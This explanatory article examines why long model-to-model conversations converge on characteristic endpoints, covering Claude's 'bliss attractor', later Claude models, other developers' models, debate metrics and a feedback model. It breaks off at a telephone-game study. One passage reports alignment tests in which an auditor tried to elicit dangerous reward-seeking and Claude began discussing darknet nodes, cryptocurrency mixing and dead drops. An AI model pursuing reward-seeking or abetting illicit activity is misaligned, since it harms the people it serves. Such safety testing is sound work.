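# Why long conversations between language models converge: training text, attention and optimisation as explanations

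## How a conversation between two models works, and what an attractor is

Two language models can hold a conversation without a person taking part if a short program passes each model's reply to the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with its model Claude Opus 4, includes a typical case. Staff connected two copies of the model and gave them little more than lines such as "You have complete freedom". The copies greeted each other and politely discussed what to talk about. By the middle they were admiring each other's descriptions of consciousness. They then moved on to thanks and "Namaste", and near the end one sent only a folded-hands emoji and the word "[Silence]", to which the other replied "[Perfect stillness]". Nobody had asked for any of this, and most of the company's other open-ended runs developed in the same way. Anthropic called the result an "attractor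 state", a term from mathematics.

To explain why separate runs end up in the same place, we need to know what the models compute and what they pass to each other.

### What a single model does

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. The program running the model converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them (sampling), and adds it to the end of the sequence. It writes a message by repeating these steps, running the model on the longer sequence each time, until it draws a token that means "end of message".

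In slightly adapted notation, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the formula as

p(next token is i | s) = exp(zᵢ(s)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(s)/T)

where s is the text so far, zᵢ(s) is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a 73% chance and the second 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero the first token wins every time, which goes by the name of greedy decoding.

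The "text so far" is the model's context, which is all the text it can use when it generates a reply. This includes all earlier messages and any system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set the model up. Most current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head has its own learned rule for weighting the tokens.

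The learned rules sit in the weights, billions of numbers that training sets. Pretraining comes first: the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an optimiser nudges the weights whenever the prediction is poor. The product is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training makes an assistant out of it, usually in stages:

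- In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example conversations with good answers.
- In preference training it sees pairs of answers, one marked as better, and its weights shift towards producing the better kind.
- In reinforcement learning it writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers combine these training methods differently. Anthropic says it used human feedback, Constitutional AI (feedback based on a written set of principles) and training on selected character traits for Claude Opus 4. OLMo's developers publish saved copies of this open family of models from several points in training, so outsiders can run the same conversation on each copy. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an early 2026 post from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, did this.

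### The loop, turn by turn

Call the two models A and B. A conversation then goes like this:

1. The program gives A its system prompt and an opening line. A samples a first message, m₁.
2. The program adds m₁ to B's context, and B samples m₂ from p_B(next message | B's system prompt, m₁).
3. The program adds m₂ to A's context. A samples m₃ from p_A(next message | A's system prompt, opening, m₁, m₂).
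4. The program goes on in this way for a fixed number of turns, often 20 or 30, where a turn is one message by one model.

The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the context and the tokens before it. The weights don't change during the conversation, so neither model learns from the other the way it learned from training, and only text carries over from one turn to the next. So if A's tenth message is far more effusive than its second, either the text in A's context made effusive tokens more likely or the sampling produced them by chance.

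The set-up is called self-play when A and B are instances of the same model, and mixed-play when they are different models. Ko and Geiping (2026) ran both in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

Post-trained models read conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which marks every message as coming from either the user or the assistant. The usual template has no label for another AI, so in step 2 the program gives each model a transcript that labels the model's own past messages "assistant" and its partner's "user".

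As a result, both models act as assistants, and neither has a task it needs help with. In one run from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a copy of GPT-5.2 offered to tailor a career plan if the other would send its job function and field. The other copy replied that it had no job and asked for the same details back. The stalemate ended when one of them simply picked "engineering".

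A commenter under *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that smaller Claude models often resist the idea that their partner is another Claude, unless a system prompt explains the set-up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 produced the label for the human's turn and then claimed to have been a human all along. The evidence is only one person's experience and a single transcript, but it is consistent with the input the template gives the model.

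### Fixed points, cycles and basins

The word "attractor" comes from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics about applying the same rule over and over. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves alone. Take the rule "halve the number and add 1":

10 → 6 → 4 → 3 → 2.5 → 2.25 → … → 2
0 → 1 → 1.5 → 1.75 → 1.875 → … → 2

A cycle is a set of states that the rule visits in turn, for ever. Take "subtract the number from 10":

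3 → 7 → 3 → 7 → …
4 → 6 → 4 → 6 → …

The two rules behave differently when something disturbs them. Push the first one off its fixed point, from 2 to 2.4, and it comes back: 2.2, 2.1, 2.05. Push the second from 3 to 3.5 and it alternates between 3.5 and 6.5 from then on. Only the first rule has an attractor, a state that draws in its neighbours. (Cycles can be attractors too; this one isn't.)

The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Repeated squaring, for example, has an attractor at 0 whose basin is every number between −1 and 1. Starting at 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on towards 0, while starting at 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and ever larger numbers. Starting points that are close together can therefore lie on opposite sides of a basin's boundary.

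The endpoint of a conversation is the content or style it has settled into by its last turns. An attractor is an endpoint that conversations reach from different openings and return to after a small disturbance. Transcripts that all end alike are evidence that different openings lead to the same endpoint, but they don't show whether conversations would return to it after a small disturbance.

Text can settle into a repeating cycle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Starting from the same sentence, Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a different pair, one in which a story "commences" and one in which a narrative "begins".

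Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a looser version with sampling on. Over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, each text came out close to the one two rounds earlier. They scored this as 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The alternation continued even when they disturbed the process by picking a random prompt each round or rotating among four models. This supports the second half of the definition, at least for paraphrasing.

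### Where the borrowed terms fit loosely

Unlike halving a number and adding 1, sampling can give different results from the same start. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and ran each start twice without interference. In the main setting, where the loop keeps adding to a transcript, about 35% of these pairs finished in different clusters of text. Saying that an opening "leads to" an endpoint is therefore a claim about probability, and showing that a disturbance moved a conversation requires a rate of different endings above that 35%. Randomness also delays settling. Geng and colleagues saw greedy runs fall into small loops within a few steps, while sampled runs kept producing new sentences for much longer.

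A bigger problem is that a conversation keeps its history. In the paraphrasing experiments, the model receives only the latest text, so when a sentence recurs, the system has returned to an earlier state. In a conversation, the fifth identical goodbye has a longer context before it than the fourth, and Farid points out that, strictly, the process never returns to an earlier state. Statements about loops therefore have to refer only to the recent tokens.

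Every model has a maximum context length, so the number of possible contexts is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a random process that moves between roughly T^K states. Such a process can have a stationary distribution, a set of long-run state frequencies that it tends towards. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, T^K has about 470,000 digits, so a 30-turn conversation visits only a tiny fraction of the states.

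The formula above gives every token a nonzero probability, so plain sampling can in principle get from any full window to any other. Over an infinite run, the starting point therefore stops mattering, and there are no separate basins. On this strict reading, the attractors people describe in conversations would be metastable states, which last a very long time but eventually end.

A process can stay in a temporary state for a very long time. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) documents "trap states" in models that fill in blanked-out words, where the process stayed in place for thousands of steps. These steps are not conversation turns, so the number doesn't carry over, but the result shows how easily someone watching a short run could mistake a trap for a final state.

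Longer runs sometimes change the result. At 30 steps, very large insertions of foreign text in Kaplanski's data seemed to produce less lasting shifts than somewhat smaller ones. After another 50 steps, that difference had shrunk by 73% and was indistinguishable from zero. The run in which Opus 4.5 claimed to be human also ended too early to show whether the claim would last. As the commenter under *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noted, the partner had just asked a question when the run reached its 30-turn limit, so the claim may have been a passing slip.

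The amount of history the program keeps also matters. When Kaplanski's loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left about 36% of runs outside their original cluster at the end, compared with around 50% when the loop kept the full history. The model was the same in both cases, so a "basin" in this sense depends on both the model and the loop.

### Three things that "shared" can mean

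People often say that models share an attractor. That can be any of three claims.

In convergence across repeated runs, the same model, given the same opening, reaches the same endpoint each time even though the sampling differs. Explaining this only requires that something in the opening or the weights outweighs the randomness in sampling, and the opening alone might be enough.

Convergence across topics means that the same model reaches the same endpoint whether the conversation starts with zoos or corporate tax. The topic therefore cannot be the cause, and the remaining candidates are the things present in every run, namely the weights, the system prompt, the template and the loop.

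Different models reach the same endpoint, so the explanation has to be something they share, such as overlapping training text, the transformer design, similar training methods or the loop in which each model responds to the other's output.

Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, the main results of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* come from five openings that are all variations on "talk about whatever you like". Agreement among the five is therefore closer to agreement among repeated runs of one opening than to agreement across different topics.

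Ko and Geiping come closest to separating the three. They ran self-play debates on 20 topics, turned each final message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When they repeated selected settings with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions. Across topics, each model's final messages fell in a broad region of its own rather than at a single point, and for five of the eight models, messages were more spread out at the end than at the start. The pattern remained when neutral roles replaced the supporter and opposer roles. They report that different models ended in separate regions, with no region common to all.

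That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the models' regions differ but overlap a good deal. The headline separation score exceeds 1 for every model, but it can't fall below 1 because it includes the model's own spread in the distance to its rival. A companion score in the appendix leaves the spread out, and it is below 1 for four of the eight models. For those four, the nearest rival's endpoints lie closer on average to the centre of the model's region than the model's own endpoints do.

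Wang and colleagues suggest instead that their cycle reflects a statistical optimum common to many models, because it persisted when they rotated among models. But models can share the form of an endpoint without sharing its content. The prologues from Qwen and Llama, for example, each had two steps but used different sentences.

Four possible causes come up often. With feedback, a tendency in one message makes the same tendency more likely in the next, so a slight lean grows over many turns. Ko and Geiping trace this account of the Claude case to Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. Training text could matter because different models learn from much the same writing, in which certain kinds of passage reliably lead to certain kinds of ending. Attention could matter because some heads copy earlier passages or favour particular positions in the context, whatever the subject.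 Optimisation could matter because the procedures that set the weights may push separate models towards similar solutions, or push one model towards a narrow character that shows when no user is steering it. These explanations are partly compatible, because feedback needs a tendency to amplify and the other three try to explain where it comes from.

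## What long model conversations converge to

Before comparing these four causes, we need to know what they have to explain: where conversations end up, how often, and whether different models end up in the same place. We start with Claude Opus 4 because it is the best-documented case.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average and 553 times in one of them. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and both appeared in at least 99% of transcripts. A word's presence alone means little, because ordinary words such as "every" and "never" are just as widespread in the same list and we have no comparison figure from Claude's other long conversations. Still, an average of 60 uses of "dance" per conversation is odd.

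The copies nearly always talked about the same subject, but their emoji varied more from run to run. The most widespread, 💫, appears in 65.5% of transcripts, and the folded hands emoji appears in 42.5%. The spiral 🌀 averages 15 uses per transcript, but a single conversation contains 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total.

Anthropic reports that 90 to 100% of conversations quickly turned to consciousness or to the copies' own existence. It gives no percentage for the later move to cosmic unity and spiritual language, saying only that "most of the interactions" had reached this stage by turn 30. Ko and Geiping's summary says that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, including the final symbols, which is more than Anthropic reported.

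Two AIs given an open-ended prompt are likely to talk about being AIs, so tests in which Claude had a job to do are more informative. In its automated alignment tests, Anthropic gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and had an AI auditor talk to it. About 13% of these conversations reached the same blissful state within 50 turns. In one of them, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Claude began with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency mixing and dead drops, moved on to the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and finished with Zen phrases about a gateless gate, though nothing in the task called for them. Still, most of the task conversations didn't reach this state, so an assignment usually keeps Claude out of it for at least 50 turns.

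Anthropic also let the copies end their open-ended conversations at any point, and they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically ended the conversations before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began.

### Later Claude models

The blissful ending didn't survive into later models. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the experiment on several Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The opening lines were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The text of the card gives these main subjects and endings:

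| Model | Most common subject | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness (share not stated) | Capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and celebratory emoji (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not stated | Exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
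| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappears from the 4.5 generation onwards. With 200 conversations per model, a figure like 32% has a sampling error of about 6 or 7 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

The change of subject is harder to interpret. Consciousness dominates fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, but the model typically opens by asking its partner what its experience is like right now, which another reader might well classify as consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary that reads extra values off Anthropic's charts, classifies roughly another 30% of Mythos Preview's conversations as "introspection". If that reading is right, about 80% of its conversations are mainly about the models'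 inner lives.

Counting rules also matter for the older models. The same summary gives a figure of only about 35% for consciousness in Opus 4 conversations, while Anthropic had reported 90 to 100% for that model a year earlier. This is probably because the earlier figure counts conversations in which the subject came up, while the later one counts those in which it dominated. The opening lines of the conversations also differed.

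The endings are easier to tell apart. Anthropic found an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Older models tend to use stars and infinity signs, several of the 4.5 and 4.6 models tend to use waves and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview uses a set that includes seedlings and moons.

In one Mythos Preview run, the copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. Each promised to let the other have the last word, but both kept replying until one sent a turtle. Anthropic notes that the model also tends to wind down conversations with people sooner than they expect, so this endpoint looks like an exaggerated form of its usual behaviour.

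An informal test supports this. When a user sent only "hi", over and over, Claude Opus 3 treated it as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 supplied a fun fact for each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos Preview often invented epic stories that ran for dozens of turns. Anthropic ran this test at scale only on Mythos Preview, so the comparison with the other models is anecdotal. Still, the user contributed almost nothing, which suggests that a model can drift in a characteristic direction without another model influencing it.

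Anthropic's later system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) have no comparable figures. Neither lists a section on self-play in its contents.

### Models from other developers

The MATS researcher who ran OLMo's saved copies also looked beyond Claude, comparing models from several developers. Each ran for 30 turns on the same five open prompts, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The endpoints differed by model and, in the researcher's judgement, were roughly consistent across the prompts. GPT-5.2 built systems with version numbers, and Grok produced what the researcher describes as word salad. Other endpoints included a farewell ceremony that the copies could not stop and a 15-article governance framework that they refined endlessly. OLMo had no characteristic endpoint, and its runs wandered over varied topics with some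 goodbye loops.

Each model had only five conversations, one per prompt. If a model reached a particular endpoint only 55% of the time, all five would still reach it in about one case in 20. The judgement that the endings were alike also came from a single reader.

A commenter, wyatt_walls, noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the start as if they were two AIs. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't indicate this, so the commenter suspects that those runs used a different system prompt, which is inactive in the published code. If so, the Opus 4.5 entry isn't comparable with the rest.

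The catalogue's side experiments are more interesting than its main table, although most of them are single runs. In one, the researcher asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. Each asked the other for its level and goals so that it could tailor a training plan. They stayed on the topic but fell into the habit of building something, in this case a tool for settling arguments about how different gyms grade their routes. They polished its wording and finally sent each other the same two lines ("Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale") again and again.

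The researcher then tried to forbid the habit with a new system prompt, which told GPT-5.2 to talk like a person and gave it nine prohibitions, including ones on protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees. The copies began by reflecting on being busy but not satisfied. By turn 22 they had built a branching system for choosing a ten-minute action, and they ended with rules for writing one crude sentence. When the researcher combined the prohibitions with the climbing prompt, three runs stayed on climbing throughout, though the copies ended up analysing a slipping foot as chains of cause and effect, with an engineer's precision.

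This is fairly good evidence that the tendency is strong. It doesn't cleanly test whether conversations return to an endpoint after a disturbance, because the prohibitions were there from the start and nobody disturbed a conversation that had already settled. The prohibitions also put words like "protocol" and "decision tree" into both models' contexts, which may have made the models more likely to produce those things.

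Giving one copy of a model the role of a human user didn't restore normal conversation either. Two copies of Grok started with a bored office worker's question about pivot tables and ended in capitalised bulletins on fantasy football, video-game bosses and beer. In Claude's version, the two copies exchanged hearts and goodbyes at length before the "user" announced that the laptop was closing.

The researcher also paired Grok with Claude Sonnet. They invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it, and performed a "rite of encoding". Sonnet then pointed out that they were probably stuck in a pattern and suggested stopping. Grok agreed in the same ceremonial language, and the two finished by sending each other a wave emoji set between black squares. Neither model simply imposed its own endpoint, but one conversation isn't enough to tell what such pairs usually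 do.

*Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) reports five attractors for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, but it measures something different, so it doesn't clearly add another developer to the list. Bricknell gave the model each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset, then asked it to "deeply feel" into which part of itself was most alive. The answers, converted into numerical vectors, fell into five clusters. The preceding conversation predicted the cluster moderately well (kappa = 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One cluster was "sensual / embodied", and about a fifth of the input conversations bordered on pornography.

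The models in this experiment don't talk to each other, and each conversation yields a single answer, so the clusters can't be endpoints in the sense used here. A commenter also objected that the unusual question accounted for much of the result, and suggested checking whether the clusters still appear with a neutral one. The result does support the more modest claim that the text already in the context strongly influences what the model writes next.

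### Measuring endpoints in debates

Ko and Geiping tried to measure how different two endings are, which reading transcripts doesn't settle. Each of their debates ran for 20 turns and opened with a neutral statement on the topic, and both sides received arguments for their position from the website ProCon.org. The models were mostly small or cheap ones, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in 10-turn self-play, for budget reasons.

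The vectors that represent the messages would normally reflect the topic more than anything else, which is why they subtract the topic average:

xᵢ = eᵢ − (average of e over all responses on the same topic)

If two responses on one topic have the vectors (5, 1) and (7, 3), for example, their average is (6, 2). Subtracting it gives the centred vectors (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which represent only how each response differs from others on its topic.

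For each model A, they then compute a basin separation score from its self-play endpoints:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, where B is the other model for which this average is smallest. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation.

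As explained earlier, every model clears that threshold automatically, but a line of algebra gives a fairer one. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance D² between their centres. Therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

If two models' endpoints filled exactly the same region, D would be 0, their spreads would be equal, and both would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. Nemotron's score of 1.50 means that the squared distance to the nearest other model's centre is at most half of Nemotron's own spread. Even a high score can come from a tight cluster that lies inside another model's broad one.

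Ko and Geiping's other evidence is better. Self-play debates start in a shared region and drift apart as the turns go by. They also had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate every turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1, and the profiles are easy to tell apart:

- Claude Haiku scores 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself. The next model mentioned, Qwen 3.5, scores 0.116.
- Grok 4.1 has the lowest agreement (0.123) and the highest rate of rebuttal (0.186).
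- Nemotron is intense (0.843) and agreeable (0.837), and it hardly ever rebuts anything (0.028).

The Haiku result matches Anthropic's finding that half of Haiku 4.5's open-ended runs are mainly about the conversation itself. Anthropic used free conversation rather than assigned debates, and the two teams measured different things with different tools. They still found the same peculiarity in the same model, which is some of the strongest evidence that endpoints are model-specific.

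#### When different models meet

For mixed-play, Ko and Geiping ask how far each model moves from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. Write s_A and s_B for the two self-play endpoints on a topic, and m_A for where A ends after debating B. The partnerward pull on A is

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A pull of 0 means that A hasn't moved in its partner's direction, and 1 means that it has gone the full distance.

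Suppose each message is represented by two numbers instead of 384. A's self-play endpoint is (0, 0) and B's is (10, 0). After debating each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 4).

1. A has moved by (3, 4), and the direction to its partner is (10, 0). The dot product is 3 × 10 + 4 × 0 = 30. Dividing by 10² gives a pull of 0.3.
2. The part of A's movement that doesn't point at B is (0, 4). Its length is 4, or 0.4 of the original distance, which Ko and Geiping call off-axis drift.
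3. B has moved by (−2, 4), and its direction to A is (−10, 0). That gives a pull of 20/100 = 0.2, so A moved further towards B than B moved towards A.
4. The two endpoints were 10 apart and are now 5 apart. This is a contraction of 50%.

Contraction depends on the sideways drift. If B had drifted the other way and ended at (8, −4), both pulls would stay the same, but the endpoints would be about 9.4 apart and the contraction would shrink to about 6%.

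In the actual debates, the mean contraction was 23.6% over 17 pairs, 16 of them distinct, since Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 appear in both orders (9.0% and 11.7%). GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano contracted by 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart than in self-play. The average pull per model ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku moves little toward its partners and draws them toward itself, and that GPT-4.1 nano is malleable.

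The evidence is stronger for Haiku's end of that scale than for GPT-4.1 nano's. Haiku debated five other models and pulled harder than each of them, though only barely harder than Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one listed pair, with another OpenAI model, so its high pull may be specific to that pair rather than a general property of the model.

A more basic problem is that the pull isn't zero when there is no influence. Suppose three endpoints are unrelated, so they point at right angles to each other: s_A = (1, 0, 0), s_B = (0, 1, 0) and m_A = (0, 0, 1). The formula gives α = 0.5, with an off-axis drift of 0.87. This happens because s_A comes from one particular run. A fresh run of A will usually land somewhere less extreme, and the formula counts part of that difference as movement towards B. Real endpoints aren't unrelated, so the true no-influence value is probably lower, but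 it depends on how much repeated runs vary and can differ between models. In the debates, the average off-axis drift per model was between 0.73 and 0.89, larger than the average pull in every case. A pull of 0.3 or even 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of influence until someone compares it with repeated self-play on the same topics.

Contraction avoids this bias, because random variation affects both distances equally. But the two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from different ones, so some of the 23.6% may just reflect two models discussing the same point at the end of a debate.

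Trait scores give a clearer sign of influence, and at least some traits seem to spread from one model to another. Ko and Geiping subtract a model's average score in self-play from its average with a given partner. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves, and no other partner caused as large an increase. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 raised their partners' flattery the most.

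After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about their opinions on the topic, using a scale from 1 to 5. With different partners, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral, and some GPT models that began opposed became more supportive. Grok kept its strong position even where its messages had come to resemble its partner's. Two models can therefore converge in style while still disagreeing, and a measure of text similarity can't distinguish convergence in style from convergence in opinion.

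### Repetition between base models

All the models so far were post-trained as assistants. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) uses two base models, which have not had this training. They are Mistral Nemo Base 2407, with 12 billion parameters, and Llama 2 13B hf, with 13 billion. Meta publishes the assistant version of Llama 2 separately, with "chat" in its name.

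They started 50 conversations from 50 sentences, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, with no system prompt or chat template. They count one message from each model as a single turn, so their 25 turns are 50 turns in the sense used here. From reading the transcripts, they judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition before the end. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. They also built an automatic detector, but they tuned its thresholds to match their manual labels, so it isn't an independent check.

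One conversation opened with a line about train stations at night. It moved to coffee shops in various American cities, and then to a list: "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by the pharmacy, the post office, the library, the bank and so on. It contains no thanks, farewells or talk of consciousness. In the 15 conversations that didn't repeat, the text often drifted off topic, sometimes abruptly into code or columns of numbers.

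So models can fall into loops without any assistant training. It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary model conversations, because each model saw only its partner's latest message and could write at most 50 tokens. Many messages stopped mid-sentence, and the next model continued them, with only that fragment to keep the conversation on topic. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that a higher token limit might change the pattern.

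### Two separate things to explain

The first question is why conversations without a task so often lose variety. This happens in several Claude generations, in GPT-5.2 and between two base models from different companies. It isn't inevitable, since 15 runs never looped and the large majority of Claude's task-directed conversations stayed out of the blissful state.

The second question is why the endings differ. The most useful evidence is the change within Anthropic's own models. In the same experiment, with the same kind of opening, the blissful ending went from 32% of conversations in Opus 4.1 to none in the 4.5 generation. Anything common to all these models, such as the loop itself or attention as a general mechanism, can't explain that drop by itself. Something that changed between the generations must be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the transcripts what it was.

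None of these studies found an endpoint common to all models. The closest is a loosely similar pattern in which messages get shorter, goodbyes repeat, and the models end by exchanging a symbol or a blank line. This pattern is missing from the base-model example and appears mostly in runs where the program kept prompting the models for messages after they had said goodbye.

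## How a conversation amplifies small tendencies

Suppose a model tends to write very slightly more warmly than the conversation calls for. Its first message goes into its partner's context. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so the partner's reply is warm too, plus whatever warmth the partner adds by itself. The first model now has two warm messages to continue from. After enough turns, the conversation can become warmer than either model would be in a single reply.

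Scott Alexander set out this explanation in June 2025 in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, crediting earlier partial versions, especially one by the blogger Nostalgebraist. He starts with an experiment in which Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT the "distracted boyfriend" meme and asked it, hundreds of times in a row, to generate the same photo five seconds later. The early frames continued the scene with small distortions. After hundreds of frames, every person had turned into a grotesque caricature of a Black person and the rest of the scene had vanished. Asking for the same image back, which the model can't reproduce exactly, has the same result. Alexander suggests that the model has a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which is barely visible in one picture but builds up over a hundred. On his account, once everyone in the picture is Black, another push in the same direction can only exaggerate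 their features.

He thinks Claude has a similarly slight lean towards talk of consciousness and bliss, which he attributes to the character its training gave it. The lean is too small to show when someone asks about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when a conversation has no task. He calls this "just a theory".

The analogy is loose because the pictures took hundreds of steps, while most of Claude Opus 4's conversations had reached the spiritual stage by turn 30. Either Claude's tendency is stronger than the image model's, or a conversation amplifies a tendency faster than an image loop does. The second is plausible because a conversation keeps all its earlier messages, while the image loop passes on only the latest picture.

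### How much a small lean can grow

Write b(t) for the strength of some tendency at turn t, where 0 means absent and 1 is the ceiling, a message that consists of nothing else. The simplest version of the feedback explanation is

b(t+1) = g·b(t) + c

Here c is the lean that a model adds by itself at each turn, and g is the gain, which sets how strongly the previous turn's tendency carries over. Both number rules used earlier to introduce attractors have this form. "Halve the number and add 1" has g = 0.5 and c = 1, and "subtract the number from 10" has g = −1 and c = 10.

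Starting from b(0) = 0 with a lean of c = 0.02, three values of the gain produce the following:

| Turn | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 26 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1 (ceiling) |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1 (ceiling) | 1 (ceiling) |

With g = 0.9, the tendency levels off at c/(1 − g) = 0.20, because the conversation then loses a tenth of 0.20 each turn and the model adds the same amount, 0.02. With g = 1.05, the tendency grows as b(t) = 0.4·(1.05^t − 1) and passes 1 at turn 26.

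The three columns are nearly the same after five turns, so a short conversation is a poor guide to where a long one will end. A small change in gain makes a large difference later on. A drop in gain from 1.05 to 0.9, or a change in c, would therefore be enough to explain the loss of the blissful ending after Claude Opus 4.1, without a dramatic change of character.

An extreme ending doesn't prove that the gain was above 1. With g = 0.98 the tendency also approaches 1, but slowly, reaching 0.45 by turn 30. Conversations that start with the opposite tendency, such as coldness, are better evidence. Negative values of b represent that tendency. With g = 0.9, every conversation ends at 0.20, however cold its start. With g = 1.05, there is a tipping point at −0.4, so a conversation that starts at −0.39 slowly gets warmer, while one that starts at −0.41 keeps getting colder. A gain above 1 therefore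 produces two basins, rather than the single basin produced by a gain between 0 and 1.

Feedback explains why a tendency grows, but not which tendency grows or why the gain is as large as it is. If we change c to −0.02 in the equation, the conversation moves just as fast in the opposite direction. The variable b could stand for gratitude, version numbers or lists of errands, and g is a number that we put in.

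In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, two Anthropic researchers who worked on the Claude experiments ran into this gap when asked about Alexander's essay. Sam Bowman said that Alexander's account "feels about right". Kyle Fish wasn't too surprised that two copies of a model would push each other to some extreme, but he would never have guessed that they would reach this particular one almost every time. He suggested that Claude may have many such leanings and that this one is "subtly stronger than the rest of them". In the equation, that means a slightly larger c or g, which mostly restates the puzzle.

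### Measuring the gain in chains of text

Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that some traits carry over from one model to another. The best data for estimating how much carries over come from a version of the telephone game.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the output to a fresh instance with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts, five runs per text, six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it for a new one, or continue it. Software scored every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

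For each combination they then fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s · (value at the start)

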